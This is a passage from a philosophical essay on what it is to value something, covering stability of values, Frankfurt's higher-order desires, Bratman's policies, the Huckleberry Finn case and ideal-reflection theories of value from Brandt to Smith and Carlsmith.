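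Stability protects bad policies as well as good ones. Millgram points out that children copy their policies from parents, television and other children, so those policies are likely to conflict. Bratman requires that the policies that make up a person's values not conflict, so few of the copied ones would qualify until the child had sorted them out. But to sort them out, she seems to need her own view of which to keep, and having such views is part of what Bratman's account was meant to explain.

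Bratman can still explain why the aversion to divorce in Watson's example is not a value, since the person has no policy of treating it as a reason. Someone else might give weight, when deciding what to do, to a rule against divorce that she took from her parents and never questioned. On Bratman's account she may well value staying married, even though she may have kept the rule only because she has never examined it.

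### Stable identification

Raibley (2013), in *Values, Agency, and Welfare*, requires more than a policy. Raibley defends the view that a person's life goes well to the extent that she realises her values. A rival view, that it goes well to the extent that she gets what she desires, has trouble with urges and compulsions. On many versions, satisfying an urge to knock down icicles or a compulsion to wash her hands could do her as much good as achieving what she most cares about.

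Raibley excludes such cases by requiring both a lasting favourable attitude to a thing for its own sake, such as loving, enjoying or esteeming it, and stable *identification* with that attitude. A person identifies with an attitude if she tends to regard it as representing who she is and who she wants to be. The attitude must also shape her feelings and deliberations, and she must be disposed to treat it as justifying what she does. A compulsion to wash one's hands can last for decades and still not meet these requirements, because the sufferer does not see it as part of who she wants to be.

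Raibley and Bratman agree that merely thinking something important is not enough to make it a value, because a value has to play a justifying role. Both would seem to deny that Barak still values his partnership. He may identify with his old devotion, but it no longer guides his deliberations or feelings, and his reasoning about Abby no longer moves him to act. Raibley requires the first of these for valuing, and Bratman requires the second.

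Bratman and Raibley differ over when a value can begin. Bratman treats values as policies, which a person can adopt in a moment, so he can easily say that the man who gave up meat overnight has a new value. Raibley builds stability over time into the meaning of "valuing", which makes it harder to say that the man has a new value on the first day, unless a tendency to last is enough. Raibley's definition also makes it true by definition that values are stable, as does Tiberius's definition of value commitments. This is reasonable in a theory of welfare, where the aim is to decide which attitudes matter.

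Raibley adds that nobody really values a thing while ignorant of its true nature. Stable identification does not guarantee that knowledge. A man might identify for forty years with his devotion to a charity that had been stealing from its donors all along, then lose that devotion within a minute of reading the accounts. His devotion is persistent and independent of the moment, but it is not stable under reflection, because reflection includes having the facts in view.

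### When steadiness becomes a fault

Lenman describes a teenager called Derek who falls into bad company and adopts a neo-Nazi ideology. As he matures, he starts to see it as hateful nonsense and considers replacing it with something more humane. But he worries that this would break the continuity of his outlook, and wonders whether it would be better to keep the ideology he started with.

Lenman calls this thought stupid and compares Derek to a traveller, who will not get far if he keeps changing direction but should turn round if he is going the wrong way. Lenman values an outlook that one can live with throughout life, but he never claims that this outweighs everything else. Derek's case also shows why it is worth separating the kinds of stability. He should keep his outlook if he wants it to persist, but let it go if he wants one that survives reflection, because he has reflected and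 it has failed.

Young Derek would despise the decent life he later leads. Lenman thinks mature Derek can ignore this, because young Derek's point of view is unreasonable. Lenman accepts that dismissing a past outlook from one's present one may look circular, but answers with the point about Neurath's ship. This is plausible, but a man who had drifted from liberal decency into fascism could dismiss his younger self in the same words. To tell the two men apart, we have to look at what they came to believe or how they came to believe it.

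Outside events can also make steadiness dangerous. Millgram imagines a Jewish philosopher in Germany in the 1930s whose policies are to take his old supervisor's advice, to base no major decisions on outlandish rumours, and to keep politics out of his career. These policies are sensible for an academic in ordinary times. Then he loses the right to hold his post, his supervisor tells him not to take it so seriously, and the outlandish rumours concern what is happening to people who have been arrested. Millgram argues that nobody can plan for what they cannot foresee, so people need a way to act when their policies no longer fit the world. A strong presumption against reconsidering them would be a serious handicap here.

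Most instability is less serious. In the *Republic*, Plato presents the "democratic man", who follows the whim of the moment, as a warning about what happens to a soul without order. Simon Blackburn, in a book on the *Republic*, asks what is supposed to be so terrible about him. Lenman thinks the question is fair, and agrees that a person who never indulged a whim would not be very good company. But he adds that this no more counts against stability than oppressive legal systems count against the rule of law. In any case, a change of whim need not be a change of value. Someone who spends one Saturday fishing and the next at the races may have thought for thirty years that Saturdays are for doing as one likes.

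Lenman also distinguishes lapses from fractures. In a lapse, a person acts against standards that she holds before and afterwards, as Mara does on her 21 late evenings. In a fracture, a person lives large parts of her life by outlooks that condemn each other. His example is Derek Parfit's Russian nobleman, a young idealist who intends to give away his estate when he inherits it, but fears that middle age will have made him conservative by then. He feels contempt for the man he expects to become, who will be embarrassed by his youth.

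Bratman's appeal to regret has a doubtful implication for the nobleman. He can predict that he would later regret giving the land away, just as the diner can predict that she would regret the second glass. If anticipated regret discredited his present view, he ought to keep the land. He will naturally reply that he does not trust his later self. Bratman can allow for this, because he says only that planning agents *normally* identify with their future points of view. But then anticipated regret can settle a conflict only if the person already has some reason to respect her later judgement.

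The nobleman could arrange things so that his older self had no choice. In *A Planning Agent’s Self-Governance Over Time*, Bratman (2017) says that Ulysses managed himself successfully over time by having himself tied to the mast, but did not govern himself, because the ropes took away his self-government when the sirens called. The same would be true of a nobleman bound by a contract he had come to detest. Lenman suggests looking for a life that both the young and the old man could respect. If there isn't one, he says, the problem may have no solution.

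How stable a life is also depends on how finely one describes it. Bratman discusses Sartre's example of a young man who must choose between staying with his mother and fighting with the Free French. He decides to stay, then changes his mind and decides to fight. Each time he acts on something he values, and he does not think either value outweighs the other. Bratman thinks that switching makes him less self-governing over time than keeping to his first decision would have. Yet he may have had the same general plan throughout, to give loyalty its due, and both values may have been stable while only his choice between them changed.

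Sticking to a specific plan can also be stubbornness. A law student who learns that she has conclusive reason to switch from criminal law to tort should switch, and she keeps her larger plan of earning a law degree. Similarly, Mara could replace her midnight rule with one that suited a new job and still care just as much about being rested.

### Values that are still forming

People sometimes start using a standard before it is fully formed. The philosopher Agnes Callard uses the word *aspiration* for acquiring a value on purpose. An aspirant has a partial sense that something is worth caring about, and acts on that sense in the hope of seeing the thing's worth properly later. Nora Ammann, who studies how human values change, gives the example of Daniel, who falls asleep at a jazz concert but suspects he is missing something in the music. He spends weeks listening carefully and going to more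 concerts, and gradually comes to love jazz.

On the second evening, Daniel may well want to go home, and he may criticise that want by appealing to a love of jazz that he does not yet have. His standard keeps changing because he understands it better with each concert. An afternoon's reflection could not show whether he will keep that standard, because he needs more experience of jazz rather than more thought about it.

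This is a problem for anyone who thinks that a standard must have fixed content, but less of a problem for the narrower claim that a standard must not give way to the want it is used to judge. Daniel still believes there is something worth hearing when he gets bored, and his conviction lasts as long as his plan to find out. That is enough for him to fault his wish to leave. If months of attentive listening left him just as bored, he would have to give up the criticism, but it would have been reasonable while the question was open.

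Aspiration also shows that a person can change their values well. Ammann argues in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* that some changes in people's values are legitimate and others are not, including changes influenced by AI systems. For her, legitimacy depends on how the change happens, not on whether the new value is good. Another of her characters, Elsa, ends up loving jazz as much as Daniel does, but her change is illegitimate because she has joined a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological pressure and drugs to make its members love it.

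Ammann proposes, as a starting point, that legitimacy depends on how far the person determines the change herself and whether she could slow, stop or redirect it. This fits the two cases well, because Daniel could have stopped going to concerts at any time, while Elsa could not easily have stopped. But it is hard to reconcile with having a child. Parents often come to value things they had not cared about before, and they cannot halt the process halfway, yet few people would say that this makes their love for the child illegitimate.

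A value can also keep its authority even if it came from an illegitimate change. Nobody chooses their upbringing, and if values that came from outside a person's control could never serve as standards, hardly anyone would have had a standard to begin with. What happens after the change matters more. Suppose Elsa leaves the cult, recovers, learns exactly how its leaders worked on her, and still thinks jazz is worth her time. The history of this value gave her a good reason to examine it, but now that she has done so and still holds it, it is hard to see why she should disown it.

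She cannot rely on such an examination while she is still in the cult, because the pressure that gave her the value is also shaping her thoughts about it. The changes that undermine a value's authority are therefore those that leave a person unable to reflect on it properly, or that she would reject on learning how they came about. If the nobleman expects to hear good arguments for keeping the estate, he should start considering them now. But if he expects only to grow fond of comfort and stop thinking about the poor, he has no reason to defer to his future self.

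### The stability the argument needs

As already argued, a standard must be independent of the moment and persist for as long as the plans it guides. Resistance to reconsideration is a useful habit because it saves time, but criticism does not require it. A person who re-examined her values every morning and kept them would still have good standards.

A person can criticise a want by a standard that would not survive reflection. But if she is to go on endorsing the criticism after asking whether the standard itself deserves her support, the standard has to be stable under reflection. Suppose that young Derek once felt friendly towards an immigrant in his class, and reproached himself for weakness. He was really criticising a want, because his standard had lasted for some time and did not change with his feelings. Mature Derek, though, would take back the reproach, and would think that the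 friendly feeling had been the best thing about him. The person with the leftover aversion to divorce is in a similar position, except that she has already reflected.

A person will rarely be certain that her attitude is stable under reflection. Lenman requires only that she have some confidence that the attitude, and her endorsement of it, would hold up if she thought further. That seems about right for ordinary life, where people have to judge their wants long before they have finished thinking.

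Stability doesn't make a value good. Imagine a second Derek who also reconsiders his ideology in middle age, knowing the facts and under no pressure, and keeps it. His outlook may have all four kinds of stability. Lenman says that he has never supposed unity was the only thing worth caring about, and that when he condemns a person like this he relies on everything else he cares about. Some Kantian philosophers hope to show that the second Derek must have made a mistake in his reasoning. If they are wrong, other people can still call him hateful, and may have to stop him, but they can't assume that more reflection would change his mind.

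## Why a reflective judgement should outrank a desire

Mara's judgement that being rested matters more than another episode inclines her to switch off the television, while her desire to watch inclines her to leave it on. On 21 evenings the desire was stronger. If both are states that move her to act, why should anyone say that she acted on the wrong one?

### Frankfurt's addicts

Harry Frankfurt proposed an answer in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). People have desires about their own desires, which he called higher-order desires. Wanting a cigarette is a first-order desire, and wanting not to want one is a second-order desire. Frankfurt was most interested in *second-order volitions*, in which a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act. Some second-order desires are not volitions. Watson describes a man who wants to crave heroin because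 he is curious what the craving is like, but who may not want to act on it.

Frankfurt contrasts two people addicted to the same drug. The unwilling addict hates his addiction. As Rostbøll explains, he has conflicting first-order desires but also a second-order volition, because he wants to act on his desire to refrain. The other addict is a *wanton*, Frankfurt's term for someone with no second-order volitions. He may also have conflicting desires and be clever about getting the drug, but he "does not care about his will", in Frankfurt's words (quoted in Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory*).

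If the unwilling addict and the wanton both act on their craving, they will behave in much the same way. For Frankfurt, a person exercises freedom of the will by bringing his will into line with his second-order volitions. According to course notes from Pomona College, neither man is free, the addict because his will is not the one he wants, and the wanton because there is no will that he wants.

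Mara resembles the unwilling addict, though her case is much milder. She wants to watch, but she also wants not to act on that desire. This explains why she can feel defeated by her own desire, but it does not yet explain why she should have followed her second-order volition instead.

### One more contender

Watson objects that second-order volitions are just desires, so adding them to a conflict can only "increase the number of contenders". Someone could be a wanton about her second-order desires, having several and not caring which won. Suppose Mara wants not to be moved by her desire to watch the episode, but also wants not to be moved by her fussy concern about bedtime. A third-order desire might favour one of these second-order desires, but then one could ask why that third-order desire should settle the conflict.

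Frankfurt granted that nothing in theory limits the series of higher-order desires, and that only common sense and perhaps "a saving fatigue" keep a person from extending it forever. But he thought that she could stop without being arbitrary if she identified *decisively* with one of her first-order desires, because this commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders and leaves no further question to ask.

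Watson replies that if being decisive just means refusing to consider desires of a still higher order, stopping is still arbitrary. If the commitment involves more than that, the commitment itself gives the desire its special status, and higher-order desires are unnecessary. People can commit themselves directly to a course of action, as Mara does when she decides to go to bed without forming any view about her desires.

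If we say that Mara herself, rather than any of her desires, must choose between them, we still have to explain her choice. Millgram notes that this view pictures a person as a ghost standing behind her own mind and intervening in it.

### Checking a sum

In *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987), Frankfurt compared reflecting on one's desires with checking a sum. Someone adds up a column of figures twice and gets the same total. She could keep checking forever, but stopping need not be arbitrary. According to Holton's lecture notes *Identification* (2009), she stops because she decides that no further checking is warranted. Frankfurt also seems to require her to expect her answer to be "endlessly confirmed by accurate reviews of it".

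This is a claim about stability under reflection, and it improves on the 1971 answer by giving the person a reason to stop reflecting. Mara need not ask whether she endorses her endorsement of sleep if she has good reason to expect the same answer each time.

Holton doubts that a person who settles on a belief needs to expect that endless further reviews would support it. She might settle on it while admitting that she may later change her mind, even about whether to stop checking. He also thinks that the comparison with belief fits inner conflict badly, because someone torn between two desires may embrace one and treat the other as an "outlaw" without predicting what endless reviews would find.

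It is also unclear what the reviews are meant to check. A sum has a right answer, so agreement between careful checks is evidence that the total is correct. But someone who believes that seven eights are 54 will get the same wrong total every time. Frankfurt excludes her checks by requiring that checks be "accurate", since hers break the rules of arithmetic. If an accurate review of Mara's desires has to be right about whether sleep is worth more than the episode, then her wish gets its authority from a judgement of worth, as Watson thought. If the review only has to be right about whether she still has the wish, then repeated agreement shows that the wish is stable, but not that it should take priority.

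In *The Faintest Passion* (1992), Frankfurt denied that a person can escape ambivalence by an act of will. He appealed instead to *satisfaction* with a desire, which means that she feels no pull to change it. This ends the regress because, although one can ask whether she stands behind a decision, the absence of a pull is not a further attitude for her to endorse.

But a person may feel no pull to change because she is exhausted, or because she has never imagined living differently. Elsa may have been satisfied with her love of jazz while the cult was drugging her. Sayre-McCord and Smith, in *Desires…and Beliefs…of One's Own*, report a similar worry, that a higher-order desire may be unchallenged but still arbitrary or unconnected with what the person values. Taylor, in *Identification and Quasi-Desires*, argues that the account fails because it depends on a person's attitudes towards her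 own desires.

*The Passivity of Self-Satisfaction* argues that critics who complain about Frankfurt's lack of normative foundations often miss his aim, which was to understand how people can avoid being passive about what they care about. Satisfaction may be a good account of being at peace with one's desires, but it cannot explain why a judgement should outrank a desire, because a person can be at peace with a desire she has never judged.

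### Policies that connect a life

Michael Bratman agrees with Watson that a hierarchy made only of desires has no privileged level. He puts policies at the upper level instead, because they help make someone the same person over time. But beliefs and desires can last just as long. Bratman's answer, according to a review of his *Structures of Agency* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, is that an intention refers to the person who will carry it out. When Mara decides on Sunday to go to bed early on Wednesday, her intention is about what she herself will do, much as a memory is about what she herself went through. A lasting taste for crime dramas need not refer to any other time.

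This does identify something special about policies. But Millgram daydreams about policies he would follow if he suddenly became rich. Those policies also refer to his later self, and they still do not express where he stands.

Millgram also doubts that Bratman can exclude policies that a person holds only because it is expedient to hold them, as he does, and still rely on policies to settle what judgement leaves open. People need policies partly because their judgements of worth leave many questions open. A driver, for example, may have no better reason to take one highway to San Francisco than another, and just has to pick. But someone who adopts a policy because she needs some policy may follow it without taking it seriously. Millgram compares her to a professor who is sure that a student cheated, but pretends throughout the hearing that the student did his own work because the university's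 honour code requires it.

Sayre-McCord and Smith ask whether a person could have a policy of treating something as a reason while believing that it is not one. If she could, it is hard to see why the policy in particular would represent her. If she could not, then having the policy seems to amount to judging that the thing is a reason, and Bratman would be relying on the kind of judgement he was trying to do without.

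A policy may also have limited control in practice. Bratman says that a policy against treating one's desire for revenge as a reason would exclude two trains of thought, one that starts from "I desire revenge" and one that starts from "Revenge is a justifying consideration". The reviewer does not see how it would exclude the second, which never mentions the desire. Mara's policy of giving her craving no weight could fail at midnight for the same reason, since she is thinking that the detective is about to name the killer, and that thought doesn't mention her craving.

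### Settling conflicts

Lenman builds on Bratman's work but starts from the problem that reflection is meant to solve. If a person's first-order desires all fitted together, she would feel no pressure to reflect. Nobody's desires do, and Lenman thinks nobody can realistically hope to make them. But a person can hope to form commitments and policies that fit together reasonably well. Reflection therefore gets its authority from settling conflicts that first-order desires cannot settle.

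In a sense, conflicts between desires can be settled without reflection, because the strongest desire can win. Lenman compares this to a society that leaves disputes to whoever has more power, when its members could have talked them through. He must be claiming that reflection settles conflicts better. He judges this by whether the person ends up with a life she can live with over time, and by that measure, letting the strongest desire win has turned out badly for Mara.

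Reflection does not always settle conflicts, though. Holton raises the possibility that someone's decisions form a cycle. Suppose Mara has a free evening and chooses the gym over the series, the series over ringing her sister, and ringing her sister over the gym. She has settled each pair but still doesn't know what to do. She could rule out each option once it loses, but then the result would depend on which pair she compared first. If she started with the gym and the series, she would end up ringing her sister, and if she started with the series and the phone call, she would end up at the gym. Lenman's argument supports reflection only when it produces commitments that fit together.

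### Endorsement as the source of reasons

Christine Korsgaard makes a much stronger claim in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), that reflective endorsement is the source of reasons. On this view, a desire gives someone a reason to act only if she can endorse acting on it when she reflects. If that is right, Watson's objection no longer applies, because the pull of the episode gives Mara no reason to act without her endorsement and so does not compete with her reflective judgement.

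Korsgaard also holds that practical reason has only one law, the categorical imperative, Kant's principle that one should act only on principles one could will everyone to follow. In the argument Lenman criticises, she starts from the idea that people choose whole actions, meaning acts done for a purpose. Suppose Arthur travels from Vermont to New York City to buy paper clips. The trip serves his purpose, but it makes no sense. A rule about taking the means to one's ends gives no way to judge whether the act and its purpose together are worth choosing. Korsgaard concludes that only a categorical imperative provides a way to judge this.

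Lenman replies that Arthur's other purposes explain why the trip is silly. Arthur doesn't want to spend the money, has no urgent need for paper clips, and is happy with the ones he can buy near home. This seems enough to answer the argument from whole actions. It does not refute the claim that reasons depend on endorsement, which one could hold without accepting the categorical imperative.

### What goes into a judgement

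Watson thinks people usually begin by asking which course of action is most worth pursuing, not which of their desires should move them, and they often come to value things they had not previously wanted. The reasons for an action are also reasons for wanting to be moved to do it. Mara therefore wants her concern for sleep to move her because she judges that sleep is worth more, and that judgement gives the wish its status.

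To outrank a desire, a judgement needs some authority of its own, which can come partly from how the person reached it. When Mara decides on Sunday that being rested matters more than another episode, she can consider both how much she enjoys the series and how she feels the next morning. At midnight she just wants to know what happens next, and she can want that without comparing it with anything.

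T. M. Scanlon's account of desire fits the idea that a reflective judgement should outrank a desire. As Holton summarises it, to desire something is to see it as a reason for acting, and people then have to weigh how things seem against their further judgements about reasons. A stick half under water looks bent even to someone who knows it is straight, but she does not give the look the same weight as the knowledge. Frankfurt objected that Scanlon's account was too intellectualised. That may be true of hunger, but the objection is weaker for self-criticism, which already involves thinking about reasons.

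This gives a judgement a presumption in its favour, provided the person has considered what makes the desire attractive. If Mara made her midnight rule without noticing that the hour she spends on the series is the only one in the day when she relaxes, she overlooked part of its appeal. A desire that keeps coming back may be a sign of such an oversight, though a craving can keep coming back even when the person has considered everything relevant.

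### Huckleberry Finn

In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, a boy, Huck, helps an enslaved man, Jim, escape down the Mississippi. Huck believes that Jim is his owner's property and that helping him is wrong. He sets out to turn Jim in, but when he meets men hunting for runaways he lies to protect Jim, then blames himself for being weak. The case became a standard example in philosophy after Jonathan Bennett discussed it in 1974. On Nomy Arpaly's reading, Huck's considered judgement is wrong and his impulse to protect Jim is right.

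The case is difficult for most of the views above. By Watson's test, Huck's helping Jim looks like the same kind of failure to act on one's values as Mara's late evenings. If reasons depend on what Huck endorses, he had no reason to protect Jim, which is very hard to believe.

Huck got his belief from the people around him, but Watson could not easily dismiss it as a leftover from his upbringing, like the aversion to divorce. The person with the aversion no longer sees any justification for staying married, whereas Huck thinks his belief is justified and cannot think of an answer to it. Nor is the belief only a reaction to the pressure of the moment. When Huck later has time to think, he decides to help Jim again and expects to go to hell for it.

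Sayre-McCord and Smith think that Huck acts freely, because his desires and actions respond to the evidence that he and Jim share a common humanity. They call a person *autonomous* only if he acts on his values and those values respond to the reasons he has, so Huck is not autonomous by this definition.

Huck's judgement fails in the way that Mara's rule might have. He has considered the owner's claim to Jim but left out Jim's claim to be free, and his impulse responds to what he left out. This does not show that impulses are generally better guides than judgements, since another boy with the same opinions and less sympathy might have had an impulse to collect the reward.

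### Owning what one disapproves of

Frankfurt also wanted to explain what makes some desires more truly a person's own than others. In a passage Scanlon quotes, he says a person should no more be identified with everything that goes on in his mind than with everything that goes on in his body. Chen (2024), in *Frankfurt's concept of identification*, agrees that the idea of identification captures this kind of ownership.

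Sayre-McCord and Smith think that people cannot disown an attitude just by disapproving of it. An alcoholic may sincerely want her desire to get drunk not to move her, but that desire may still be a central part of who she is. Sayre-McCord and Smith propose that an attitude is a person's own if it is *robust*, meaning that it stays stable through experience, new information and reflection. Robustness is different from strength. Someone might want to watch late-night films as strongly as she wants to play the guitar regularly, even though only the first desire would fade if she thought about it.

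They apply the same test to beliefs. A mother may be as confident that the Sydney Swans are the strongest Australian Rules football team as she is that her son is a responsible supermarket employee. Many kinds of news could change her mind about the team, but almost nothing could change her mind about her son. Similarly, a person's racist beliefs may be her own even though she denies having them.

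On this account, an attitude can be robust because the person has thought about it carefully or because she is impervious to thought. The alcoholic's craving may be robust, but it is not stable under reflection, because she, like the smoker, does not endorse it. Sayre-McCord and Smith accept that robustness carries no normative weight by itself. Their account therefore separates what a person is like from what she ought to act on. Huck's sympathy and his opinions about slavery may both be his own, but that doesn't settle which he should act on.

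They also connect valuing with reflection. On their view, a person values something if she desires it and believes that it is good. They find it plausible that this commits her to thinking that her desire would survive experience, information and reflection. Suppose she wants a desire to move her, but expects that the desire, or her wish to act on it, would disappear if she examined it. It would be odd to say that she values what she desires. If they are right, valuing something commits a person to a prediction about further reflection that can turn out to be false.

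In *Free Action and Free Will* (1987), Watson weakened his earlier view by granting that someone may fully embrace a course of action she does not judge best, because it is fun or thrilling. Mara might judge that sleep would be better and still watch the episode wholeheartedly, without feeling that anything had defeated her. Her judgement would still count against her want, but it would no longer determine her standpoint. The concession does not support Frankfurt's hierarchy, though, since she need not have any desire about her desires.

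### What Huck would think on fuller reflection

The best reply to the Huck case is that Huck has not reflected enough. He has seen Jim grieve for his wife and children, and was surprised that Jim cares about them as much as white people care about their families. If he thought about what this implies, he might well give up his belief that people can be owned and endorse his wish to protect Jim. A defender of reflection can then say that a judgement outranks a desire only if the judgement is stable under reflection, and that Huck's is not.

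The weakness of this reply is that it appeals to hypothetical reflection. Frankfurt, Bratman and Lenman all looked for authority mainly in the person's actual attitudes, such as her commitments and policies. Huck's actual attitudes support turning Jim in, so the reply depends on thinking he has never done, and nobody can be sure where that thinking would lead. Many educated people thought about slavery at length and went on defending it, and more schooling might only have taught Huck better excuses. If we say they must have reflected badly because good reflection would have led them to reject slavery, then the wrongness of slavery decides the matter and the appeal to reflection adds nothing.

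The reply also doesn't help Huck on the river. He has to choose between a judgement he can defend and a feeling he can't, and he cannot consult the opinions he would reach after years of thought. Anyone who says his values supported helping Jim must mean the values he would have come to hold, because the ones he would have professed at the time did not.

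## Whether ideal reflection would settle a person's values

The best defence of Huck's values appealed to what he would have thought if he had reflected longer. Several philosophers have tried to say exactly what longer or better reflection would involve. They hope that the result of such reflection is what a person really values, or what is really good for her.

Accounts that appeal to ideal reflection look beyond what a person endorses now, because she can be wrong about it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives invented examples. Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, but the puppy is a robot that feels nothing. Betty is passionate about a cause, but would drop it if she realised that she only wanted to impress her friend Beatrice. Giovanni thinks that it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, that it is permissible to buy the suit instead of giving the money to save a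 distant child, and that there is no morally relevant difference between the two cases. These opinions are inconsistent, and if he had to give one up, he would give up the third.

One could instead look for a standard for a person's good that doesn't depend on her attitudes, but if it need have no connection with what moves her, she might not see why she should care about it. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, calls this a problem of alienation. A general desire to pursue her good, whatever it turns out to be, doesn't solve the problem, because one can still ask why anyone should have that desire.

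Idealised reflection is meant to avoid both problems, because the standard comes from an improved version of the person herself. On most of these theories, the improved person's attitude also explains why something is valuable. Sleep is worth more than the episode, for Mara, *because* an improved Mara would favour it. Her attitude is therefore unlike the reading on a good thermometer, which is 20 degrees because the room is at 20 degrees.

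### Five proposals

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt asked which desires would survive if a person brought the relevant facts to mind repeatedly, vividly and at appropriate times. He called this cognitive psychotherapy, and he wanted it to be free of influence from praise, blame or evaluative language. Suppose Mara has avoided dogs since one bit her when she was four. On Brandt's account, her aversion is irrational if going over the facts about dogs in this way would make it fade.

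Brandt's test depends on how the facts would affect a desire, not on whether they count against it. This keeps hidden value judgements out, but it can give odd results. A paramedic who dwelt on every injury she might have to treat could lose her wish to do the job without learning anything that counted against doing it.

David Lewis, in *Dispositional theories of value* (1989), defines a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. For Lewis, valuing a thing means desiring to desire it, conditions are ideal when someone has the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it, and "we" means the speaker and people relevantly like him. Mara would have to imagine a month of good nights and a month of late episodes as fully as she could, and then see which of her desires she wanted to have. Watson's objection to Frankfurt applies here too, because a desire to desire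 something is still only a desire, however well informed it is.

Peter Railton's proposal in *Moral Realism* (1986) is about a person's good. In his example, Lonnie, a traveller, feels miserable in a foreign country and longs for a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie, in his situation, to want clear fluids. The informed Lonnie is advising the actual one, so he needn't want the same things for himself. Similarly, a fully informed Mara would have no use for a book about sleep, but she might want the actual Mara to read one.

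Michael Smith also thinks of the improved self as an adviser. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) revisits the theory he published thirty years earlier in *The Moral Problem*. On that theory, a thing is desirable if people would want it for its own sake once their beliefs and desires were immune to reasoned criticism. Their beliefs would have to be free of ignorance and error, and their desires would have to be suitably general and form a maximally coherent and unified set. Smith added a much stronger condition, that everyone who met these requirements would end up wanting the same things.

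The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky applied the idea to humanity as a whole in 2004. He proposed that a very powerful AI should act on people's *coherent extrapolated volition*, which is roughly what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. The AI would extrapolate these wishes as people wanted it to, and act on them where they converged.

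### Smith's two philosophers

Most of these proposals allow people to differ, as long as each person's reflection reaches a definite result. Smith needs everyone to agree, and he explains why in his contribution to the 1989 symposium with Lewis and Mark Johnston. Philippa Foot had compared moral people to the citizens who defended Leningrad during the siege. Reason did not require those citizens to love their city, and this did not trouble them. Smith replies that a Leningrader can cheerfully admit that she would have loved Berlin if she had grown up there, and would be silly to disapprove of Berliners who do. But he argues that if caring about justice were like this, it would be just as silly to disapprove of someone who cared only for himself, and he thinks people rightly panic at this idea.

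Smith requires agreement among all possible beings whose desires are immune to reasoned criticism, not just among everyone alive. He imagines that everyone intrinsically desires only that the world contain as much pleasure as possible. Their agreement would still be accidental, since people in another possible world could all have wanted something else.

Smith now admits that he had no good argument that ideal reasoners would end up with the same desires. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who each examine the other's premises and reject them on what seem to them good grounds. Shinger becomes a utilitarian, who wants as much welfare as possible, and Shcanlon a contractualist, who cares about which principles people could reasonably reject. If one of them is reasoning badly, he must have started from premises that lack credibility. But Smith cannot identify those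 premises by asking what ideal reasoners would agree on, because their agreement is what he is trying to prove. In 1994 he blamed such failures on group-think or intellectual arrogance. He now concedes that he never showed how to recognise either without already knowing which desires ideal reasoners would share.

Smith still thinks that all reflective agents have the same moral obligations, but he now argues for this from what an agent is. He thinks we can rank agents by how well they form beliefs and satisfy desires, just as we can rank parasites by how well they feed off their hosts. He no longer relies on careful thought about existing convictions to lead everyone to the same conclusions.

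Shinger and Shcanlon are a problem for Smith because he expects different people to agree after ideal reflection. But suppose one student finds both of them persuasive and will absorb the outlook of whichever she studies with first. A theory of a single person's values has to specify what she would value after ideal reflection, even if it doesn't require different people to agree.

### Knowing what every life is like

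To compare whole lives, an improved self has to know what each is like from the inside. David Sobel argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that no single point of view can hold all this knowledge. For example, part of the experience of an Amish person who has never known another way of life is not knowing one, so an improved self who remembers ten years as a New York banker can't have that experience.

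Sobel considers letting the adviser live each life, forget it before starting the next, and then recover all the memories at once. But it is far from clear that anyone could take in so many lives, or that each would still seem as it did to the person living it. Connie Rosati (1995) makes the related point that what people can appreciate depends partly on their own character. A timid climber and a daring one would learn different things from climbing the same mountain, and nobody can be both timid and daring at once.

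A defender can reply that most questions require much less than this. To decide between sleep and the episode, Mara only needs to remember clearly what each kind of evening is like, and she has had plenty of both. The objection is strongest when someone is choosing between ways of life, which is also when they would most like an adviser.

### An adviser too unlike the person

The knowledge might also change the adviser too much. Murphy (1999) reports Rosati's objection that acquiring enough information to assess possible ways of life would so transform a person that her new desires would have no authority over the person she actually is. John Rawls's theory of justice asks what imaginary people would agree to without knowing their place in society, and Murphy compares Rosati's objection to the doubt about why their agreement should bind anyone real. Murphy doesn't think such worries are decisive.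 Sobel suggests that a vastly improved self might see the actual person as we would see ourselves after severe brain damage, and think that she would be better off dead.

Carlsmith imagines "galaxy Joe", an improved version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe recommends filling the world with tiny mirrored machines that compute something no human could understand. He says it's a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious. Carlsmith could instead create a world of puppies playing in the grass, but galaxy Joe tells him this would be a terrible mistake. By hypothesis, Carlsmith would agree if he went through the same process of improvement. But he can't tell from this whether the process showed galaxy Joe something precious or turned him into something alien.

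Railton's version does a little better here because his adviser says what the actual person should want in his situation, not what the adviser wants for himself. Galaxy Joe might therefore recommend the puppies after all. But the actual Joe would still have to trust galaxy Joe's idea of what is good for a limited creature, and that idea may be as strange as galaxy Joe's other opinions.

Tiberius's argument in *Full Information and Ideal Deliberation* is a difficulty for accounts of ideal reflection that give a person more information but leave her character alone. If people need stable commitments to survey their lives at all, information alone can't settle what they value. Mara could know exactly how both months would feel and still need some view about whether comfort, achievement or company matters most. If she already holds such a view, her adviser's verdict depends on a value that the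 information didn't supply. Without one, it is unclear how she reaches a verdict.

### Which procedure counts as ideal

Carlsmith's best guess had been that a person's values are what an idealised version of her would value, but he thinks this view has problems when one tries to specify the idealisation. He contrasts people with Clippy, an imaginary robot whose designers wrote "maximise paperclips" into a slot in its program. One could make Clippy cleverer and check that the slot still contained the same instruction. People have no such slot, only a tangle of desires, habits and opinions. Idealisation is supposed to turn this tangle into a definite set of values, so nobody can pick the right procedure by checking its result against a set that existed beforehand.

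Even full information would not determine the procedure for reflection, because a person who had it would still have to settle her conflicts. She might have to decide, for instance, how far to trust her intuitions about particular cases when they clash with a simple principle. Scientists can defend a preference for simplicity by pointing out that it tends to lead to true theories, but on the views discussed here, there is no independent truth about a person's values for simplicity to lead to.

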